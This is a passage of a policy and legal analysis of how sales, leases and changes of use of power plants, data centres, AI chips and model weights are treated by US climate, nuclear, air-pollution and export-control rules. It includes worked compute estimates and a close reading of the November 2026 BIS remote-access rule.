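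The other is renewal of the air permit. In June 2022 DEC refused to renew the permit for the Greenidge plant in the Finger Lakes, citing a dramatic increase in its emissions from bitcoin mining. WBEN's *North Tonawanda residents call for halt to crypto-mining operations* (2024) reported that residents urged DEC to do the same to Digihost. Renewal lets the regulator examine how a plant's use has changed, whether or not the plant has been sold. It can be a slow remedy, though. Greenidge was still running more than two years after the refusal.

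The North Tonawanda judgment has limited application to data centres. The PSC already had to decide whether to consent to the sale, and the climate law only required it to consider climate as part of that decision. A company that buys a data centre supplied by the grid does not ordinarily need the PSC's consent, so the PSC would have no decision in which to consider climate.

The judgment could still matter where a data centre has its own generators and the buyer needs DEC to transfer an air permit, because DEC's consent to the transfer is arguably also an administrative approval. The court did not consider that situation, and Earthjustice notes that the state has since weakened parts of the climate law.

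### Consent for reactor licences

The consent requirement for nuclear reactors is broader. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act prohibits the transfer of a licence, "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control", unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consents in writing. A buyer therefore cannot avoid the requirement by purchasing the licence holder's parent company. Before consenting, the NRC must obtain full information and find that the transfer complies with the Act.

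Even a spin-off to existing shareholders can require the NRC's approval. In 2022 the utility group Exelon spun off its power generation business, including its reactors, as Constellation Energy. The reactors stayed where they were and Exelon's shareholders received shares in the new company, but Exelon needed approval first because the reactors' ultimate parent was changing.

Section 50.80 of the NRC's reactor rules requires an application to transfer a licence to give the same kind of information about the new holder's technical and financial qualifications as an application for a first licence. The NRC also considers foreign ownership and whether money will be available to dismantle the reactor. It can therefore refuse a buyer who lacks the skill or money to run a reactor safely, even if the previous owner met every requirement.

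The review is less strict about the environment. Under NRC regulations, approving a licence transfer normally requires no individual environmental assessment, because a transfer by itself does not allow the new owner to alter the reactor or exceed the licence's limits. As a result, even a strict consent requirement can leave out the issue that opponents raised in North Tonawanda. The NRC focuses on whether the new owner is fit to hold the licence, while New York's climate law required the PSC to consider the consequences of its approval.

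### Air-pollution rules that exclude a change of owner

Federal air-pollution law treats a sale differently. The Clean Air Act imposes its strictest technology requirements on new plants and on old ones that undergo a "modification", a physical change or a change in the method of operation that increases emissions. Under the new source review programme, a company must get a permit and install modern pollution controls before it builds a major new plant or makes a major modification to an old one.

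Section 52.21 of the Environmental Protection Agency's air regulations excludes "any change in ownership at a stationary source" from what counts as a physical or operational change. The separate performance standards for new plants contain a similar exclusion. A company can therefore buy an old coal plant and keep whatever exemption from the new-plant standards the seller had.

The same list excludes an increase in hours of operation, unless a permit condition forbids it. This exclusion matters as much as the first for a plant like the one in North Tonawanda. A buyer could acquire a gas plant that runs a few weeks a year and operate it continuously, and neither the purchase nor the longer hours would trigger new source review on its own. New York's consent requirement applied to a transaction that the federal programme would not have reviewed.

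A refit can change the result. Duke Energy replaced or redesigned parts of its old coal units, which allowed them to run longer each day, and argued that only an increase in hourly emissions should count. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected Duke's argument that the law required an hourly test, so the government could look at annual emissions, which rise when a refitted plant runs for more hours.

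### Why old plants stay in use

Economists use the term "vintage-differentiated regulation" for rules that are stricter for new equipment than for old. Robert Stavins, an environmental economist at Harvard, examined the effects of such rules in a 2006 article in the *Stanford Environmental Law Journal*. Legislators have understandable reasons to write them. Building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one, and owners who invested under earlier rules can reasonably complain if the requirements change. Existing companies also tend to support rules that raise costs for new competitors.

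Strict standards for new plants make old ones more attractive to keep. Suppose an old plant costs $40 to run per megawatt-hour of electricity, and that cost rises by $1 a year as the plant ages. A replacement would cost $50 per megawatt-hour, including construction, so the owner would switch after ten years. If the law requires pollution controls that add $6 per megawatt-hour to the cost of the new plant alone, the owner would wait sixteen years.

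The delay can also increase pollution for a time. Suppose the old plant emits 10 units a year, a new one without controls would emit 6, and a new one with controls would emit 1. The rule keeps the old plant open for six extra years, which adds 24 units of pollution. The controlled plant then saves 5 units a year compared with the uncontrolled one, so it takes almost five years to make up the difference, and total pollution stays higher until nearly the twenty-first year.

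Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue looked for these effects in a 1993 study of 44 privately owned American electric utilities, using data from 1969 to 1983. They estimated the age of the utilities' equipment, their emissions and the strictness of regulation together, because each could influence the others. Stricter regulation was associated with older equipment, as the theory predicts. They did not find that older equipment significantly increased emissions, so the study only weakly supports the more worrying prediction.

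Many old plants stayed in use for more than thirty years. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on generating units that had started operating in or before 1978. In 2010 these units still produced 45% of the electricity generated from fossil fuels and 75% of the sulphur dioxide from fossil-fuel units. For the same amount of electricity, they emitted more than three and a half times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units. We can't tell from these figures how many would have closed sooner if old and new plants had faced the same rules, since a coal plant that has paid off its construction costs can be cheap to run anyway.

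A sale can strengthen the incentive to keep old equipment. If an exemption stays with the plant, the plant is worth most to whoever can use it most, who may be a buyer with a constant demand for electricity. Requiring consent for the sale would let a regulator intervene, but it would not restrain an owner who keeps the plant and runs it harder.

Congress took a different approach to sulphur dioxide in 1990, when it capped national emissions from power plants and let companies trade allowances. The cap eventually covered nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel plants, old and new, and their owners had to hold an allowance for every ton emitted. A company that bought an old plant and ran it for longer needed more allowances, just as the previous owner would have.

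## How chips and model weights differ from assets fixed to a site

When a power plant is sold, the regulator knows where it will be afterwards, roughly how much it can produce, and that the seller no longer has it. The same is true of a data centre's building. But a buyer can move chips to another site, and someone who sells model weights can keep a perfect copy.

| | Power plant | Data centre building | Chips | Model weights |
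|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it move? | No | No | Yes, to a site with enough power and cooling | Yes, over a network |
| Can its use change without physical work? | It can run for longer, but only makes electricity | Only within its power and cooling limits | Yes, through software | Yes, through new instructions or further training |
| Does the seller lose it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the seller deletes every copy |
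| How fast does it lose value? | Over decades | Over decades, and it may gain | Over a few years | Within months, commercially |
| Can outsiders see and reverse a transfer? | Usually, though reversal is costly | Usually, though leases are harder to see | Sometimes, if they can find the chips | Rarely |

### Where the differences come from

A power plant depends on a local supply of fuel and a local grid connection. A data centre's building is similarly tied to its site, since much of what a buyer pays for is the power supply. Chips need power too, but any suitable supply will do, so their owner can ship them elsewhere. The newest chips are harder to rehouse. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each rack in the company's Fairwater data centres draws about 140 kilowatts, as much as fourteen eight-chip H100 servers, and needs liquid cooling. Few older buildings could take such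 a rack, so a buyer of the chips would probably want the building as well.

The owner of a gas plant can run it for more hours without changing the machinery, as Digihost did in North Tonawanda. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plant with even more room to do this, Rock Springs in Maryland, which produces about 2% of the electricity it could in a year. But a gas plant makes electricity whoever owns it, while the work chips do depends on the software they run. Microsoft designed Fairwater so that the same chips could switch between pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data), fine-tuning and other work. A cluster used to answer customers' questions this month could be used to train a new model next month. The switch requires no building work, so it would not need a construction permit.

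Old coal plants stayed in use for decades, and the 16-year-old data centre in Alpharetta quadrupled in price in about three years. Chips, by contrast, lose value because newer ones do the same work for less money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical growth in computing power per dollar at about 30% a year. At that rate, a four-year-old chip would be worth about 35% of its original price, before accounting for wear. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A shortage can raise prices for a while, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

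Weights lose commercial value even faster. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A company that buys a leading closed model may therefore have only a few months before its competitors can download a comparable one for free. The danger does not fall with the price, though, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so a year later.

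Outsiders can observe large data centers fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to follow 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Satellite images can show a new cooling plant but not a new owner or tenant. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership through company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. It also cautions that a company may share ownership of a cluster with investors or may have pledged the cluster as collateral for a loan. If the borrower defaults, the lender could end up with the cluster even though no one planned to sell it.

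A court can order the return of a building or a shipment of chips, although in North Tonawanda the courts left the completed sale in place. An order to return weights would achieve much less, because the holder can hand back the file and keep a copy.

### Four clusters under one owner

Because chips can change jobs, a company can train a larger model by gathering existing chips instead of adding new ones. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual way to calculate the size of a training run:

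operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves, typically 30% to 50%. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, performs about 3.96 × 10^19 operations a second. In 100 days it performs 3.4 × 10^26 operations, more than three times the threshold for a frontier model in the California and New York laws.

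A training run of 10^27 operations would be about twice the size of the largest that Epoch AI lists, which produced xAI's Grok 4. The cluster would need 293 days to complete it (234 days at 50% utilisation, 390 at 30%). That is a long time when open models catch up in about four months.

Now suppose the owner buys three more clusters of the same size and uses all four for one training run. The run takes 73 days, though no one has made or installed any new chips. Four separate owners could have used the same chips over those 73 days to train four models with 2.5 × 10^26 operations each. The purchases leave the total amount of computing unchanged but put all of it into one model. If a model's abilities depend on the size of its training run, which is the premise of the legal thresholds, the buyer can now make a more capable model than any of the four owners could have made in that time.

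### What it costs to join separate sites

The figure of 73 days assumes that four clusters in different places work as well as one. In the standard method, data parallelism, each site holds a copy of the model and uses part of each batch of training data to calculate how the weights should change. The sites must combine their results before any of them can start the next batch, so a slow connection delays them all.

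Epoch AI worked out what this would involve for 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable, training a model far larger than any in use. Each batch takes about 5 seconds to process. A signal covers the distance in only 24 milliseconds, but there is so much data that sending it within a quarter of a second requires a link with 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $150 billion for the servers, and would lengthen training by at most 5%. The same delay would extend the 73 days to 77.

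That network has not been built, but companies already train models across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, though neither company has published the distances involved. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, along with older supercomputers, through a dedicated network. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

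A buyer whose clusters lack such links could use DiLoCo, a method developed by Google researchers that needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the accumulated change. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model slightly worse. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of quality by training models of different sizes with DiLoCo and with the standard method. With four copies that shared their changes every 30 steps, DiLoCo's prediction error was 2.0% higher than the standard method's for a model of 35 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and 0.3% higher for a model of 2.4 billion. With eight copies, the gap shrank from 3.9% to 1.1%.

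A small rise in error can take a lot of extra training to remove. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) used these results to estimate that going from one site to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. Applying this eight-site penalty to four clusters, which is pessimistic, gives 110 days.

| Arrangement | Days for 10^27 operations, or the equivalent |
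|---|---|
| One cluster | 293 |
| Four clusters, no loss from joining them | 73 |
| Four clusters on dedicated fibre, 5% slower | 77 |
| Four clusters using DiLoCo, with the penalty for eight sites | 110 |

Even in the worst of these cases, the buyer finishes more than two and a half times as fast as with one cluster. More recent work suggests that the true penalty is smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) changes the method so that sites no longer wait for one another. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on four groups of chips and added twelve more groups for half of the work. If adding them caused no delay, the run would take 0.5 + 0.5/4, or about 0.62, of the original time. The paper reports 0.62, with almost no change in test scores, compared with 0.80 for data parallelism.

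The four clusters need not be identical either. In the same paper, a training run combined two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest group running 18% behind the fastest. The resulting model did about as well as one trained with the fast chips waiting for the slow ones. In a separate test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links ran at only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which ordinary connections between data centres can manage.

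These models are small by current standards, since Microsoft says the largest training jobs involve trillions of parameters. The penalty for training across separate sites has shrunk as models have grown, which is encouraging for a buyer, but a run a hundred times larger could have problems that did not appear in the tests. The method also works less well with many small sites. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 of them would need about six times as much computing as a single site for the same result. Consolidation therefore depends mostly on who controls the large clusters.

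The company may not have to buy those clusters. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could rent capacity from several cloud providers and split one training run between them, so each provider sees only its own part. An investigator could look for regular bursts of traffic between the sites, but the bursts can be infrequent. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

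### Growth, ownership and a freeze

The world's stock of chips is growing rapidly, which makes it harder to get ahead by buying old clusters. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. Growth has since slowed a little, to 2.6 times a year, according to a November 2026 figure in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

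The four clusters in the example, with 400,000 chips, made up 2% of the stock at the end of 2025. If the stock grew 2.6-fold each year, their share would fall to 0.8% after one year and 0.3% after two. Growth also makes a rule that covers only new chips more effective, because about 62% of the stock would be newer than the rule after one year and about 85% after two.

If governments froze the production of AI chips everywhere, the four clusters would stay at about 2% of the stock, and a company could add compute only by taking over chips that someone else was using. Those chips would also hold their value better, because no faster ones would be coming to replace them. A new-capacity rule would apply to almost nothing, and every change in who could train the largest models would come from transfers or from owners putting their own chips to new uses.

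Acquiring existing chips can increase a company's compute only so far. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when perhaps 16 million were in operation worldwide. If it obtained all the rest, its compute would grow a little more than ninefold. At the current rate, the world's stock grows that much in under two and a half years. Consolidation therefore can't replace years of expansion, but if no one else could expand, even doubling its compute would give a company a large advantage.

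Much of this consolidation would probably happen through leases. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A single lease can move a large share of a company's compute. At the end of 2025, xAI had an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had more than a million. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, which accounts for 276,000 H100-equivalents, gave it the use of around 40% of xAI's compute.

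Some owners could concentrate their compute without any transfer. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and part of the rest runs products such as recommendation systems. Under a freeze, Google could take chips off those jobs and use them to train a frontier model. Neither a rule on transfers nor a rule on construction would cover this change, because the chips would keep the same owner and stay in the same building.

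How much this matters depends on how large an area the freeze covers. New York's pause covers one state, so the stock of compute keeps growing elsewhere and buying up existing compute gives no lasting advantage. S. 4214 would come closer to capping the total stock, because its halt would cover the whole United States. The bill's ban on upgrades might also stop a buyer from linking several existing data centres. Epoch AI's network design needs about 240 extra optical switches at each site, and a court could decide that installing them is an upgrade.

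### What happens when weights change hands

A buyer of existing chips is limited by how many there are, but a model can be copied any number of times. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each the file is 671 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit business connection running at full speed could copy it in about nine minutes, and a home connection uploading at 60 megabits a second would need about a day.

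Each copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing to make, however much the training cost. A developer can therefore license the same weights to many customers, but every customer who holds the file may become a competitor, and every copy is one more that someone might steal. This is presumably one reason leading developers usually keep the file and sell access to the model on servers they trust. A buyer who pays for exclusive ownership needs the seller to delete all its copies, but has no reliable way to check that it did. If anyone posts the weights online, the buyer permanently loses exclusivity.

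A sale of weights may therefore leave two companies able to run a model that only one could run before. A ban on training new models would not prevent this. More companies would hold the most capable models, even though the models themselves stayed the same, regardless of those companies' legal duties.

However, anyone who has the weights also needs hardware to run them. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little even to load DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter. Serving millions of users takes far more hardware. Kryś and colleagues therefore argue that releasing weights does not by itself spread a model's abilities widely, because most people can't afford the specialised chips needed to run it at scale. Governments could still regulate the chips after losing track of the weights. But people can rent chips, including in other countries, so this works only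 if the companies that rent them out know what their customers are doing.

The constraint may also weaken. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from newer, smaller models that match older ones. These do not make the older models cheaper to run, but they reduce the hardware needed for a given ability each year, so a freeze on chips would do less to contain that ability.

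The new holder can also change the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes two ways later training can add risk. It can make the model more capable, or undo the original developer's safeguards, for example by overriding training that taught the model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Neither requires bad intent, because a company that improves a model for legitimate work may also make it more useful for harm. The original developer can't test for every change someone might make, and the person making the change may know too little about the model to judge the result. A safety review done before the sale may therefore no longer be accurate once the model has been changed.

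A company that buys both an existing cluster and existing weights can do this quickly. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example could perform 3 × 10^25 operations in under nine days. That is the minimum amount of compute in the test for fine-tuned models in California's vetoed SB 1047. Much less compute may still matter, since Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that modest further development can substantially change what a highly capable model can do.

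It is also hard to decide how much compute to count for such a model. Casper and colleagues propose that developers count what they buy from others but leave out open models they download for free, because the compute used to produce those models is often impossible to trace. A company could then download a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, add 10^25 of its own and report only the 10^25. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to treat open models that had already passed a threshold separately, but they don't say how.

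## Export controls on chips that are already installed

Construction rules don't cover most changes in how installed chips are used or who uses them. US export controls cover more of these changes, at least abroad, because they still apply to a chip after its first sale. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, extended them to a data centre that takes on a different customer but keeps the same chips, owner and address.

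### How the law follows a chip

BIS regulates three kinds of movement. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end use or end user within one foreign country. Each can require a licence, regardless of who carries it out. A Malaysian company may need a BIS licence to sell a used AI server to another Malaysian company.

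Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology. National Law Review (2026) notes that a controlled chip stays under the rules after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign board or server.

Penalties can be large. Applied Materials sent chip-making machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to a restricted customer in China without a licence. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the company agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows.

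The export history of used chips also matters to a buyer. General Prohibition Ten of the Export Administration Regulations forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service an item while knowing that it was exported illegally. BIS keeps a list of aircraft under this prohibition, and in September 2025 it removed eight planes belonging to the Belarusian airline Belavia so that mechanics could work on them again. A cluster of illegally exported chips could be just as hard to sell or maintain as a listed plane.

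### Buyers with a Chinese parent

Since 17 November 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect, the licence requirement for advanced AI chips has depended on where a buyer is headquartered as well as where it is located. Anyone supplying these chips outside the United States needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, include China, Russia and Iran. There is no minimum quantity, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot buy even one H100 from another firm in Singapore without a licence.

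In January 2025 the Biden administration made this requirement part of a much wider one, the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to any end user in any country, including transfers within a country, with exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders. The rule would have covered most resales of large foreign clusters outside the allied countries.

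The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Exporters also wondered whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations. BIS told them on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, and its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere outside the United States.

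The guidance came with temporary relief for data centres already using such chips. Until BIS gives further notice, "bona fide" operators who otherwise comply with the regulations need not stop "the ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of the chips because of the guidance. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* links the relief to data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence.

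This narrow grandfathering apparently lets an operator keep running chips that arrived without the right licence. The relief does not mention buying or selling, which General Prohibition Ten lists separately from use and disposal, so a company that wants to buy those chips has no assurance that it can.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand met the demand, and those countries became some of the largest importers of advanced US AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

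BIS responded with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies while the agency is still collecting comments, which BIS is doing until mid-January 2027. The new rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The main addition is section 744.24 of the regulations. A supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. "Covered companies" here means those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the chips will go to such a data centre.

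TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 chips exceed it. National Law Review made the same calculation for newer chips.

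| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The 758 H100s would fit in 95 servers drawing a little under 1 MW, and Colossus 1 has more than 360 times their computing power. At 40% utilisation, they would take over ten years to perform the 10^26 operations needed to train a frontier model. The threshold therefore covers many customers who could fine-tune or run a strong model but could not train one from scratch in a useful time. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed more than twice as much, at 26.9 million TPP per customer a year, though it counted chips shipped rather than access to chips.

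The threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies can access, not the size of the data centre. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company, a total of 11.1 million TPP, and stay below the threshold. Renting another 100 to a second Chinese customer would raise the total to 12.7 million.

A small data centre can also need a licence under the 2023 headquarters requirement, which applies to chips supplied "for" a covered company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS now treats chips as supplied "for" a company if it remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total compute. A data centre with 100 H100s would meet this test if a Chinese company rented 60 of them, even though its size is less than a twelfth of the new threshold.

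Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings. BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", whose physical or digital links let them share resources and balance workloads "as a unified whole". Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies together provide 12.7 million TPP.

The outcome is less clear when the customer makes the link. A Chinese developer could rent 400 chips from each of three unrelated operators and use DiLoCo, the method that needs little communication between sites, to train one model on all 1,200. The operators would not be sharing resources with one another, and each might know nothing about the other two. BIS could argue that the training software turns their sites into a unified whole, but it would have trouble showing that any one operator knew about the link.

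The rule also covers indirect access. A data centre may need a licence to rent chips to a French company that trains models for a Chinese client or supplies them to one. Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt if someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

### When an installed chip gets a new use

The rule applies to installed chips because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited end use as an in-country transfer, even if the chip does not move or change owner. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty to comply falls on anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Suppliers whose sales need no licence must warn recipients of this duty, according to Jones Day's *United States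 Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

A data centre that was already providing a "significant" volume of compute to covered companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. BIS did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that anything above 12 million TPP probably qualifies. An operator that misses the deadline may face future export restrictions, but WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. It is therefore unclear whether continuing without a licence would itself be illegal or would mainly cut off the operator's supply of new chips.

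Under a separate requirement, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high there and can add more countries. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the supplier files monthly reports on the chips and the parties.

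Older country-based licence requirements cover much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and BIS normally approves applications for those countries. Under separate terms for the United Arab Emirates, BIS lets the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence.

### Four ways to take over a Malaysian cluster

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre with 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, and has no Chinese customers.

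A US company could buy the data centre without a licence. The sale would be an in-country transfer because it changes the end user, but the exclusion covers the American buyer, so the seller would only have to report the sale. A Japanese buyer would need a licence for the same site. The exclusion does not cover the tenants, and section 744.24 has no exception for data centres that American companies operate. If the site came with Chinese customers using 758 or more of the chips, the sale to the US company would also need a licence.

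A Chinese-owned buyer would need a licence even for one chip and probably would not get it. BIS presumes that it will refuse most applications involving arms-embargoed countries. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications for the H200 and similar chips for China case by case, but applicants must show, among other things, that the product has been independently tested in the United States. Applicants can meet that condition more easily for new chips awaiting export than for a cluster already running in Malaysia.

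### Buying the operator's shares

The outcome is less certain if the Chinese company buys the operator's shares. The Malaysian company would still own the chips, run them and serve the same customers. An in-country transfer requires a change of end use or end user, and on a literal reading neither would change. The operator would have a Chinese parent, but the headquarters requirement applies to an export, reexport or in-country transfer, and a sale of shares is not obviously any of these.

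A note in BIS's earlier *AI Diffusion Rule* supports this reading. It applied the headquarters test when a covered company was "a party to any transaction involving the foreign-produced item", for example as purchaser or end user. A company that buys the operator's shares is a party to a transaction in shares, not in chips. The Atomic Energy Act's wording on indirect transfers of reactor licences is much clearer on this point.

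After the share purchase, the operator could no longer buy new or replacement chips without a licence, because it would have a Chinese ultimate parent. If the parent began using 758 or more of the installed chips for its own models, BIS could treat the change of use as an in-country transfer and require a licence for that too.

The difficult case is a parent that leaves every customer in place and only collects the profits. BIS might argue that the operator is now a covered company with access to all 1,000 chips. The operator could reply that a data centre does not provide access to itself. BIS wrote in the rule's preamble that it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", but it was explaining why data centres must check who owns their customers. The remark indicates how BIS would probably view the deal, but it does not settle whether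 a transfer has occurred. The rule also lets BIS notify the operator individually that specified transactions need a licence. That could avoid the argument over access, but there would still have to be an export, reexport or transfer to license.

A buyer from an unrestricted country, such as Japan, would apparently avoid needing a licence if it bought the Malaysian operator's shares instead of the data centre itself.

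Changes in who owns the customers also matter. If a Singapore company rents 800 of the H100s and a Chinese group buys that company, the data centre starts providing more than 12 million TPP to a covered company without signing a new contract. The operator could then need a licence, even though it had no part in the acquisition.

### A new tenant, and the American exception

A licence requirement can arise without a sale. If the Malaysian operator's existing customers left and a Chinese AI company rented all 1,000 chips, the operator would need a licence because the chips would now be put to a prohibited use. If the company rented 700, it would be below the new threshold but would take up more than half of the data centre, so BIS might well apply its reading of the headquarters requirement. Renting 450 chips would meet neither test.

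Inside the United States, one American company can sell another a cluster of any size without an export licence, because an "in-country transfer" means a transfer within a foreign country. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 likewise involved no export.

Chinese companies can use the same gap. National Law Review concludes that the November rule does not cover compute rented from a data centre in the United States, because the chips have not left the country. The headquarters requirement applies only to destinations outside the United States, so it would not stop a Chinese-owned company from buying a cluster in the United States and running it there. Controls on weapons or military-intelligence uses could still apply, and investment screening might stop the purchase.

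### Resale and diversion

Sellers began offering unusually large numbers of Nvidia chips soon after BIS announced the rule. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules* relays a CNBC report of talks over thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, and two unnamed people linked the increase to the rule. One seller had told GPU Mart the same. The two unnamed people thought the chips had been meant for data centres that would serve Chinese companies.

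The evidence comes from a few market participants and covers offers, not completed sales. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that the cost of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19 about a month later, which is consistent with this evidence. But the period began before the announcement, so the rule may not account for all of the fall.

Nvidia had also begun to impose its own restrictions on customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported in early November that the company wanted cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

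Operators that lost their Chinese customers looked for American ones. This is roughly what the rule encourages, because a US buyer can take over chips in Malaysia or Thailand without the licence that most other buyers need. If those sales go through, the rule will have moved existing compute from Chinese users to American ones without reducing the total.

Export controls are harder to enforce on chips already inside China. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, cites a vendor in Shenzhen who also sells to Russians and Iranians. US law covers such resales, but BIS has few practical ways to stop them.

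Estimates of smuggling vary widely because the trade is secret. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They drew heavily on press reports. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace about $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips sold in China over three months in 2025.

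Neither estimate separates used chips taken out of working data centres from new ones that smugglers diverted in transit. The estimates show that forbidden transfers happen on a large scale, but not how often the chips come from an installed cluster. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad need a separate count because they never enter China. In July 2026, the US government accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips at a facility in Thailand, and CNBC later reported that Moonshot had also sought access in Europe.

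### Retroactive reach and the burden of checking

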